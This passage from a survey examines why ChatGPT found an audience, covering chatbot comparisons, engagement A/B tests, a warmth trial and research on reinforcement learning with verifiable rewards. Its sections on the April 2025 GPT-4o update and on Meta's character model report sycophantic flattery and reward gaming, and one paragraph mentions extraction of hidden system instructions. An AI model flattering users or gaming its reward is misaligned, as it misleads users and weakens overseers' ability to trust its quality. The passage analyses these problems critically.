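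*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), a separate study with the same main title, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use accounted for 55% to 64% of conversations in each country, and coursework was about as common as work. In just over three years, the share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves, for example by describing a worry, rose from a few percent to around a fifth or more, while the share in which they gave the model a task did not grow.

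The rise in self-expression also appeared within individual users, so new kinds of people joining ChatGPT cannot fully explain it. The chat window and the free version were there from the start, so they cannot explain the rise. That leaves changes in the models and users' growing trust and habit. The participants did paid online tasks and were willing to sell their chat histories, so the percentages may not apply to other users in those countries.

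The way a company offers a model also affects what people do with it. WildChat collects conversations from people who used OpenAI's models for free on another website and agreed to let researchers record them. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that among WildChat's Australian users, writing made up 33% of conversations, self-expression 17% and practical guidance 15%. Chatterji and colleagues found about twice that share of practical guidance in ChatGPT itself. The mix of uses was quite different even though the models came from the same company, but people who choose an unfamiliar site over ChatGPT are unlikely to be typical.

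### Other chatbots as controls

ChatGPT was not the first chatbot built on a large language model, or the first one the public could use for free. Other companies released chatbots with different base models and tuning, some on very similar terms.

BlenderBot 3 is the best control for ChatGPT's interface and price. Meta released it in August 2022 as a free chat window, open to adults in the United States without a waiting list. Its base was OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to reproduce GPT-3, so it was about a generation behind GPT-3.5. Meta had fine-tuned it on dialogue and let it search the web, but had not used OpenAI's kind of RLHF. It attracted some press coverage and few lasting users. In January 2023, the Washington Post reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had said it was boring "because it was made safe". He gave the example that it changed the subject when someone mentioned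 religion.

BlenderBot 3 shows that a free chat window was not enough to create a mass market, but several things could explain why it failed. LeCun blamed the tuning and the filters, though a weaker base model would also have made the answers less useful. Meta's name may have put some people off, and the restriction to one country kept others out.

Meta tried again with Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model trained mainly on scientific papers, which it put online on 15 November 2022. The base model was strong in its field. Meta reported that it recalled equations correctly 68.2% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the latest GPT-3. Meta had included some instructions in the pre-training data but had not tuned the model as an assistant. It offered a free demo for writing encyclopedia articles and summarising research, and users soon posted fluent articles on invented science. Meta took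 the demo down after three days.

ChatGPT, released less than two weeks later, also made things up. Schulman told Heaven that this had been the team's biggest worry before release, but they went ahead because limited tests showed ChatGPT was somewhat more factual than models already on sale. Post-training may have protected ChatGPT by teaching it to admit some of its limits. How each company described its product may have mattered just as much. Meta had offered its demo as a tool for science, where a false reference is a serious fault, while OpenAI had described ChatGPT as a research preview.

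Character.AI, a startup, did much better than either of Meta's products without tuning its model to be a useful assistant. It opened a free public test in September 2022, and users could talk to characters that other users had invented, from video game heroes to historical figures. The company trained its own models for dialogue and let users rate replies or ask for another. Although the product warned users that everything the characters said was made up, it drew a very large audience, about 20 million monthly users by August 2024. ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users that month, so Character.AI was at most a tenth of its size.

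Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on LaMDA at Google and left when the company was reluctant to release it. Google announced LaMDA in May 2021 and described it in detail the following January. The model had 137 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on contractors' judgements of quality, safety and factual support. Schulman told Patel that LaMDA was closer to a base model specialised in chat. He said it was good at playing a persona but "not so functional", and he doubted that it could have helped him with code.

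The public could not use LaMDA until August 2022, when Google began letting small groups in the United States try a few narrow demonstrations, one of which was limited to conversations about dogs. LaMDA's lack of users before 2023 is therefore no evidence about demand. Character.AI's founders built a similar kind of system but opened it to everyone, and the contrast shows how much adoption could depend on the decision to release.

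Google released Bard, a chatbot based on a smaller version of LaMDA, in March 2023. Bard was free, heavily publicized and had a chat window, but at first it had a waiting list that only people in the United States and Britain could join. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a New York Times podcast that the company had entered a "souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars. On 10 May Google moved Bard to a stronger base model, PaLM 2, dropped the waiting list and opened the chatbot to some 180 countries. The web analytics firm Similarweb estimated that visits rose from about 50 million in April to 143 million in May. As with ChatGPT's launch, the effect of the better model can't be separated from the effect of wider access, because Google changed both on the same day.

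Even with the better base model, Bard had less than a tenth of ChatGPT's visits in May, which Similarweb estimated at 1.8 billion. By early 2026, Bard's successor, Gemini, had 25.2% of the chatbot app market, according to an Apptopia estimate reported in Fortune. Google's models had improved greatly by then, and the company could also promote them through its phones and search engine.

The table places these products by base strength and post-training. It treats GPT-3.5 as the line between a weaker and a stronger base.

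| | Little or no assistant tuning | Tuned for dialogue or instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker base | GPT-3 (API); Galactica (free demo) | BlenderBot 3 (free chat); Character.AI (free chat with characters); LaMDA (small trials); Bard in March 2023 (free chat, waiting list) |
| GPT-3.5 or similar | code-davinci-002 (API, for programming) | text-davinci-002 and 003 (API); ChatGPT (free chat); Bard from May 2023 (free chat) |

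ChatGPT has the largest audience and is in the bottom-right cell, which matches the invented example where a strong base and post-training need each other. But the cell also contains two API models that the public ignored and a version of Bard that had far fewer visits. Audience size varies at least as much within the cell as between cells, so something outside the table must matter a great deal. The public ignored the API models because of their terms of access. Bard probably had fewer visits because ChatGPT had a head start of several months and gave better answers.

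With so few cases, it is easier to disprove simple explanations than to measure how much each factor contributed. One failure is enough to reject the claim that any free chatbot would have succeeded in 2022, and Character.AI disproves the claim that only a helpful assistant could find an audience. But even if base strength, tuning, interface and access each had only two settings, there would be 16 combinations to compare. The products described here cover about eight of them, mostly with one product each, and the companies all had different reputations and launch dates.

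### What the launch can bound

The launch does put a limit on what each change can have contributed. Let $D(t,i,a)$ be the number of people who would use a model built on GPT-3.5, where $t$ is the tuning, $i$ the interface and $a$ the access, including price and publicity. A value of 0 means the state before the launch and 1 the state after it. The joint effect of the three changes is

$$J = D(1,1,1) - D(0,0,0)$$

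The loss from undoing only the new tuning would be

$$L_t = D(1,1,1) - D(0,1,1)$$

If a better interface and easier access never drive users away, then $D(0,1,1)$ is at least as large as $D(0,0,0)$, so $L_t$ is at most $J$. By the same reasoning, the losses for the interface and for access are also at most $J$. The launch data don't set a minimum above zero for any of the three losses, and together they can add up to more than $J$ because the changes reinforce one another.

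The limit is very loose in practice. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users two months after its release. Nobody knows how many people had used GPT-3.5 through other companies' applications before the release, but even if five million had, the joint effect would be 95 million users. The new tuning could therefore account for anything from almost none of ChatGPT's early users to almost all of them.

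That calculation also covers only the tuning that was new in November 2022. People could already buy access to a GPT-3.5 model with supervised fine-tuning, so the launch only allows a comparison between two tuned models. Measuring the effect of post-training as a whole would have required putting the untuned GPT-3.5 base model behind the same free chat window, probably with a hidden prompt to keep it in the role of an assistant. OpenAI offered that base model to programmers through its API as code-davinci-002, but never to the public as a chatbot.

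The base model hardly changed, so the launch doesn't show how much it contributed either. Testing that would have required releasing GPT-3 with ChatGPT's post-training in a free chat window. BlenderBot 3 came closest, but it was trained differently. Schulman's history gives one hint that the strength of GPT-3.5 mattered. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a project that answered questions by browsing the web, and the early chat assistant could browse too. The team put less emphasis on browsing because the model already knew so much without it.

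## Whether tuning a model to please users keeps them coming back

A/B tests, which randomly assign live users to different versions of a model, can isolate the effect of post-training in a way the ChatGPT launch could not. Companies rarely publish these tests, but Chai Research and Meta have done so for chatbots meant for entertainment or companionship, and OpenAI and its staff have described some of the tests behind ChatGPT.

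### The Chai experiment

Chai Research runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model, fine-tuned on novels and other literature, after finding that ordinary dialogue data made the chatbot bland.

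They then trained a reward model on what users did instead of on contractors' rankings. The data was 50 million partial conversations, with a record of whether the user kept talking, asked for a different answer or gave a star rating. The reward model was usually a small version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Each time a user sent a message, the chatbot wrote four answers and the app showed the one with the highest score. A reward model that ranked answers perfectly would, on average, pick one better than 80% of what the chatbot could have written.

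Choosing among answers doesn't change the chatbot's weights, so strictly speaking this was not post-training of the chatbot. Irvine and colleagues saw it as a step towards training the chatbot itself with PPO, as OpenAI had done.

In the main test, each group of at least 10,000 new users got a different version of the chatbot for 30 days. One version had no reward model. The others had reward models trained to predict different things, and the table compares those versions with the one that had none.

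| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another answer | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user carries on talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another answer | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most did least for retention, though the retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points either way. Conversation length is therefore not a reliable guide to whether users return the next month. Avoiding bad answers seems to have mattered more, which the star ratings also suggest. A reward model trained to predict ratings of at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9.8%, but one trained to predict four stars had no clear effect.

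Irvine and colleagues say in their abstract that conversations became up to 70% longer, which "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%. That link is misleading, because conversations in the group whose retention rose 30.3% were only 16.8% longer. The largest gain in length in the main results is 54%, from a test that combined the reward model with Pygmalion, another fine-tuned version of GPT-J. Without the reward model, conversations with Pygmalion were 16.4% longer than those with Chai's own version. These two models have different weights and the same base model, but the paper reports only conversation length for that comparison, not retention.

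The retention advantage grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of days. If it started from zero on the first day, a test that stopped after a week would have shown a gain of about 17% instead of 30%. Short tests may therefore miss much of the effect.

Training the reward model on ten times more user data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added only 5. A company that already has many users can collect more of this data, which gives it an advantage over a newcomer with the same base model.

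Slower replies can cancel some of the gain. Choosing each reply from 16 candidates instead of four made conversations another 13.6% longer, but it required generating four times as much text per reply. When the team added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter.

Chai Research sells the app and reported only relative changes. A 30% rise could mean that 13% of new users were still active after a month instead of 10%, or 1.3% instead of 1%. The paper also has an "X%" where one of its results should be. Because users were randomly assigned to large groups, the paper is still good evidence that better-chosen answers bring people back to an entertainment app. The result may not carry over to tasks like checking a contract, where users may want quite different things from a model.

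### Small models against a much larger one

*Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same company, compared three small chatbots with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers took to have 175 billion parameters. Pygmalion and Chai's own model had 6 billion parameters each, and Vicuna had 13 billion. All three were tuned on conversations and used a reward model to choose answers. In the blended version, the app picked one of the three at random to write each reply. Each model could see the whole conversation, including the others' replies.

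By the twentieth day, users of the blend were spending more time on the app than users of GPT-3.5, and more of them were still coming back. The blend needed about a twentieth as much computation. For this kind of entertainment, a company could make up for a much weaker base model with tuning, selection and variety.

Base capability still mattered, however. Each of the small models on its own held users' attention less well than GPT-3.5, even though Chai had adapted them to its app and OpenAI had not adapted GPT-3.5 to it. The three models overtook GPT-3.5 only when they took turns, which they had not been trained to do. Lu and colleagues also report some details inconsistently. They call the large model both Davinci and ChatGPT, which were different OpenAI products, and they give the size of the groups as at least 10,000 in one place and 5,000 in another.

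### Fifteen versions of one Meta model

Meta went further than Chai by retraining the chatbot itself. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, built from Llama 3.1 with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The main reward model learned from trained annotators, who judged which of two responses was more engaging. The team also tried predicting users' reactions but found them noisy. They ended up using only two, whether people continued talking and whether they gave a thumbs up, to help select training examples.

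Meta tested each new version for seven days, typically giving it to 10% of users while another 10% kept the existing one. It measured breadth, which is how regularly people used the chatbot during the week, and depth, which is how much they used it if they used it at all:

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Here $S_i$ is the total use by person $i$ during the week, and $A_i$ is 1 if that person used the chatbot at all and 0 otherwise. Depth can rise just because casual users leave. Suppose 80 casual users send 10 messages each and 20 keen users send 110 each, an average of 30. If a new version drives away 20 of the casual users, the average rises to 35 although total messages have fallen. Breadth would fall, so it helps to have both measures.

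Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch improved both breadth and depth. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. These gains were over a model that Meta had already tuned for the purpose. Some of the appeal came from pictures, since Meta also trained the model to decide when to call an image generator.

Version 12 was the exception, leaving breadth almost unchanged and lowering depth by 2.9%, even though the reward model trained on users' conversations rated its answers higher 70.7% of the time. A reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. The chatbot had learned to score well in ways that users did not value, and it used far more emoji. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

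The tuning that improved the model's conversation went along with lower scores in maths and programming. Version 7, the last before the launch, scored 50.5% on a difficult maths test, compared with 68.0% for Meta's standard Llama model of the same size. On one programming test, it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0% for the Llama model.

Users did get some improvements. The second version of the model broke its character's instructions in 26.6% of test conversations, and the eighth did so in 5.8%. By the last version, unnecessary refusals in users' conversations had fallen from over 20% to under 5%. Meta didn't test whether using the chatbot more made people better off, and a week is a short time to judge that.

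### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update from ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The updated model praised users excessively, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

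Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. OpenAI had made many candidate versions and A/B tested a handful of them. Users preferred one that the company called HH, and four employees said that people who had it were more likely to come back each day. The article gives no percentage.

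The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it prolonged conversations and validated users too much. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the team's impressions against measured results. It decided to release HH.

This is the most direct evidence that a flattering version of a leading assistant brought people back more often, but it doesn't show that the flattery was the reason, because OpenAI had also changed the model's memory and given it more recent information. Choosing the winner from several candidates also exaggerates its lead, since the winner probably had some luck in the test.

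Some of the flattery may have come from the model's hidden instructions rather than its training. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted what he said were those instructions, which included "Try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by changing the instructions, the day before it began withdrawing the update.

The public reaction was very different from the test results. Users complained within days, and one got the model to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Perhaps flattery works better on people who don't know that others are getting it too. Users in an A/B test see only their own conversations, but after a public release users can compare screenshots.

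The withdrawal didn't remove all the flattery either. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back any further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues (reprinted in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). Early versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but one person who worked on the model told the Journal that the training had produced a "wow" increase in daily users.

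If that is right, post-training raised demand for ChatGPT without making the model much better at what OpenAI was testing. The evidence is weaker than Chai's, because the sources are anonymous and give no figure. The internal dashboards also counted daily users across the whole product, which can rise for many reasons.

### The protests over GPT-4o's replacement

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable" and many users found cold. One user told Altman that the upgrade had killed off a friend. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model.

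OpenAI (2026) later said that these subscribers preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style and needed time to move creative work to another model. It said their feedback had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. On 13 February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, saying only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1% of users was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number was probably higher, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries say ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users a day. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among people who had a choice. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports that only paying subscribers could select a model. If one user in twelve was paying, as in December 2026, 0.1% of all users was about 1.2% of subscribers.

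Even so, six months after the protests most subscribers were using a model other than GPT-4o. They may still have valued warmth, since OpenAI had made its newer models warmer by then. The protests are also poor evidence about the effect of tuning alone, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in its abilities as well as its manner.

A few people remained very loyal to GPT-4o. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), published in October by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported that the campaign to save the model was still going. One supporter had proposed that OpenAI publish the weights so people could run the model themselves. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through the API, but OpenAI was about to shut down the oldest version there. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o itself leaves the API.

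In a press release, the #keep4o campaign objected to the description of GPT-4o as excessively flattering and said that people depended on it for professional and creative work. Some of the attachment may be to whatever model people are used to. In *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, Blake (2026) described similar dismay in November 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire a much later model.

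People also became attached to chatbots long before GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in 2020 many users fell in love with companions on Replika, an app that used OpenAI's models through the API. Those models dated from GPT-3's time, so strong attachment did not require a recent base model or ChatGPT's kind of tuning.

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told OpenAI staff that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with people, and the company set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. ChatGPT's weekly users still grew by about a seventh between August and October, though GPT-5's cooler manner may have slowed that growth.

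### A randomised trial of warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that measured whether people were better off, which none of the company tests did. In the trial, 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

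The researchers changed the model's manner with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to or subtracted from its internal calculations while it ran. Adding it made the model more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, through humour, claims of feeling and signs of personal interest. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. They created five versions this way without changing the weights, so the results below come from the same underlying model with different manners.

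| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No clear difference |
| Social health after four weeks | No clear difference |

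Participants rated the models on scales from 0 to 100. The trial was precise enough to rule out an effect on emotional health of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, which is very small. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm version, but that benefit shrank over the month.

The warm versions' lead in engagement also shrank, from 11 points over the cold ones in the first session to 4 points by the twentieth. People's sadness at the end of conversations increased, and it increased faster with the warm versions. For 23% of participants, attachment grew as enjoyment fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would fall into that group.

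The most appealing version was only moderately warm, and the warmest one put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become warmer over time. The typical 2025 model was close to the level that people in the trial liked best. One would expect this if developers tune models towards people's preferences, but the scores cannot prove that such tuning is the cause.

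Participants assigned to discuss personal and emotional matters came to rely on the model more than those assigned to political topics. After four weeks, their emotional health was slightly worse than that of the political group, but about the same as that of people who had talked to the model only once. The researchers therefore suspect that the personal conversations replaced something more useful rather than doing direct harm.

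The trial required people to talk to the model, so it can't show whether they would have returned by choice, but it may help explain Chai's result. Chai's retention advantage grew over 30 days, while enjoyment of the warm versions in this trial faded. Both could happen with the same product if people keep returning out of attachment even as they enjoy it less. But Chai's gains may also have come from removing poor answers, which would simply have made the product better.

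### Demand as a measure of benefit

A company can make a reasonable case for watching return rates. An OpenAI spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at return rates as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to return to. A student who gets bad explanations will probably stop asking for them. Meta's chatbot became both more popular and better at following instructions, so pleasing users and helping them can go together.

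When users can't tell how good an answer is, it can please them without helping them. Someone who shows a weak business plan to a flattering model enjoys the conversation right away, and may find out a year later that the advice was bad. Thumbs-up ratings and daily return rates capture only the enjoyment, and so does any reward model trained on either.

Average use can also rise because a few users are seriously harmed. In a hypothetical test, 10,000 users each spend 10 minutes a day with a chatbot. A new version leaves 9,990 of them unaffected, but the other ten become fixated and spend eight hours a day on it. Average use rises by 4.7%, which would look like a good result in most A/B tests.

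Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither figure shows how many of these people would have been ill anyway, but they show that a chatbot's most intensive users can include people in serious trouble.

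Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The MIT Media Lab cautions that this is a correlation, and lonely people may well turn to chatbots more. Safety researchers at OpenAI suggested that ChatGPT encourage people to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company acted on the idea only months later, partly because some staff thought the study was too small.

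Demand can also fall when a model gets better for its users. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the charity Common Sense Media found that GPT-5, the model Turley said wasn't connecting with people, was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems.

Retention is therefore a poor measure of how well aligned a model is, if alignment includes acting in the user's interest. Retention could rise because of better help, more effective flattery or both. To tell them apart, a company would have to follow randomly assigned users over time and measure more than their enjoyment, such as whether the advice was correct or how they were doing months later. Even asking for ratings after 20 sessions instead of one would have cut the warm versions' lead in Kirk's trial by more than half.

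After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to treat flattery and similar faults as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. That December, under pressure from Google, Altman told staff that the way to improve ChatGPT was "better use of user signals". The Wall Street Journal reported that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from the increase in use.

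## When post-training adds skills and not only manners

Training on user signals such as thumbs-up ratings moves a model towards answers that people like. Since 2024, developers have also used post-training to make models better at solving problems. They give a model tasks in mathematics or programming, have a computer check the results, and make the successful attempts more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) traces the name to Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, and the method's popularity to R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Lambert says that by 2026 the focus had moved to training agents, which use tools over many steps.

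If post-training taught only manners, a skilled user could get most of the same value by prompting a base model well. Post-training that also teaches skills can win customers who would not have been satisfied with a base model, however well they prompted it.

### From human preferences to automatic checks

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek created R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base version of its V3 model, without first showing it example answers. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write out its reasoning and then give an answer.

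For each question, the model made 16 attempts. A program compared the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. Correct attempts earned a reward, and so did attempts in the required format. The algorithm, called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then compared each attempt with the others on the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

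Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct attempt earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are wrong, they all have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

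DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions, and the model tried each question 16 times, making about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a single attempt. Its answers became much longer. It also checked its work and tried other approaches more often, although DeepSeek had not directly rewarded either habit.

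In RLHF the rewards come from a reward model instead, and a chatbot can learn to raise its score without giving better answers, as version 12 of Meta's character model did. For this reason, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks. It used them for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because longer training on preferences could lead to the same problem.

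An automatic check is harder to fool, but it only works where a computer can recognise success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions correct answers, passed tests, valid proofs and scores in a simulator. A computer can't as easily check whether a condolence letter is kind or whether career advice suits the person who asked for it.

R1-Zero would also have made a poor product. It mixed English and Chinese, was hard to read, and was weaker at writing and general questions. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of conversational examples, more supervised fine-tuning, and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek rewarded the model for sticking to one language too, which slightly lowered its performance but made its reasoning easier to read.

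### Gains measured in compute

Before RLVR, developers could get large gains from techniques that required little compute. Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the techniques they surveyed improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Any fine-tuning involved typically used less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, not counting staff time.

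Some of these figures don't describe post-training, because the survey also covered prompts and software that don't change the model's weights. The table gives some examples.

| Technique | Are the model's weights changed? | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pre-training | Cost of running it, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | No | Over 26 on one set of language tasks | None | 5 to 50 times |
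| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | No | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| An agent that searches for solutions to programming tasks | No | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Yes | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Same |
| Training to use a web browser | Yes | Over 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | Same |
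| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | Yes | About 10 | About 2.5% | Same |

Davidson and colleagues took their results from other teams' papers and were not highly confident in any single estimate. Each gain also applies only to particular benchmarks, whereas more pre-training tends to improve a model at almost everything.

Asking a model to reason step by step is the best substitute for the training that produced R1. It requires no further training, and users could already get part of what a reasoning model does this way. But DeepSeek's template asked for reasoning from the start, so R1-Zero's initial score of 15.6% already included that benefit, and the rise to 77.9% came from training.

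Schulman, who led OpenAI's post-training team, gave an estimate for ordinary post-training when he spoke to Patel in 2024. Patel said that the current GPT-4 was rated about a hundred points higher than the original release, and Schulman replied that most of the gain came from post-training. A hundred-point gap means judges would prefer the newer version about 64% of the time. Schulman credited better data, more of it, new kinds of annotation, and repeated rounds of releasing a model and collecting feedback, but he gave no breakdown. The rating measures preference, so it doesn't separate gains in skill from gains in style.

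He added that pre-training and post-training can partly substitute for each other on any single measure. A model can reach the same rating through a stronger base or better tuning. Customers may be less willing to accept one in place of the other, because someone who needs working code in a particular format needs a model that can both write the code and follow the formatting instructions.

### How developers divide their compute

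Schulman called the split of compute between pre-training and post-training "pretty lopsided" in 2024 and expected post-training's share to grow. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours, of which pre-training took 2.664 million. Most of the rest went to teaching the model to handle longer texts, and post-training took only 5,000 hours, or about 0.2% of the total.

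The 0.2% leaves out some of the work behind V3's abilities. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on reasoning from its R1 series of models, and the 5,000 GPU hours do not include training those models. DeepSeek later reported that R1 itself took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of V3's total.

Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, is another example. Lambert says its reinforcement learning took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, or roughly 150,000 GPU hours. The scores were still rising when the team had to stop. He sees a trend towards more compute at every stage of post-training, with a growing share for RLVR.

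Leading American companies publish little about this, so the 5% for R1 may be far from what OpenAI or Anthropic spends on a current model.

The return also falls as this spending grows. Lambert describes the gains as roughly logarithmic, so if doubling the compute adds five points to a score, adding another five requires doubling it again. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues could argue that tuning was a better investment than a larger model because it was so cheap, but that argument weakens as companies spend more on post-training.

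### Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

Lambert thinks the base model sets a ceiling and most post-training helps the model reach it. Even R1-Zero's jump in accuracy could fit this view, because a model that gets a problem right once in ten attempts already has some ability to solve it, and training may only make it succeed more often.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

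$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A made-up example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters.

| | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A on one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B on one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average with one attempt | 6% | 45% |
| Average with 100 attempts | 93% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better when each model gets one attempt. With 100 attempts, the base model solves A almost always and B 87% of the time, while the trained model never solves B. Training has made the model more reliable on A without teaching it to solve anything new.

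Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, though it was less extreme. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on olympiad-level maths. Its score on new problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3% with one attempt but fell from 69.1% to 63.9% with 256. In a separate test on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 with many attempts, including all 19 that an RLVR version solved.

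Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On one set of school maths problems, the base model had found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 they checked. A model trained on R1's written solutions did better than its base model however many attempts each was given, so learning from a stronger model, unlike RLVR, seemed to add new abilities.

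For most customers, the rise from 10% to 28% is the result that matters, because hardly anyone asks a chatbot the same question 256 times, and anyone who did would still have to recognise the right answer. A company that can test answers automatically could run a base model many times and keep an answer that passes. This can replace RLVR in some programming tasks, but the company would have to pay for the failed attempts.

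### Replies to the test

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k overrates base models by counting lucky answers. They counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By that standard, an RLVR version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its base model for every number of attempts up to 1,024.

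The team argues that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, so rewarding right answers makes sound reasoning more common even though the program never checks it. But the team used another language model, trained on text from R1, to judge most of the solutions. They checked its reliability by hand, but it may still have favoured the style of reasoning that RLVR produces. Yue's team read the solutions themselves and found few lucky guesses, though only in a small sample.

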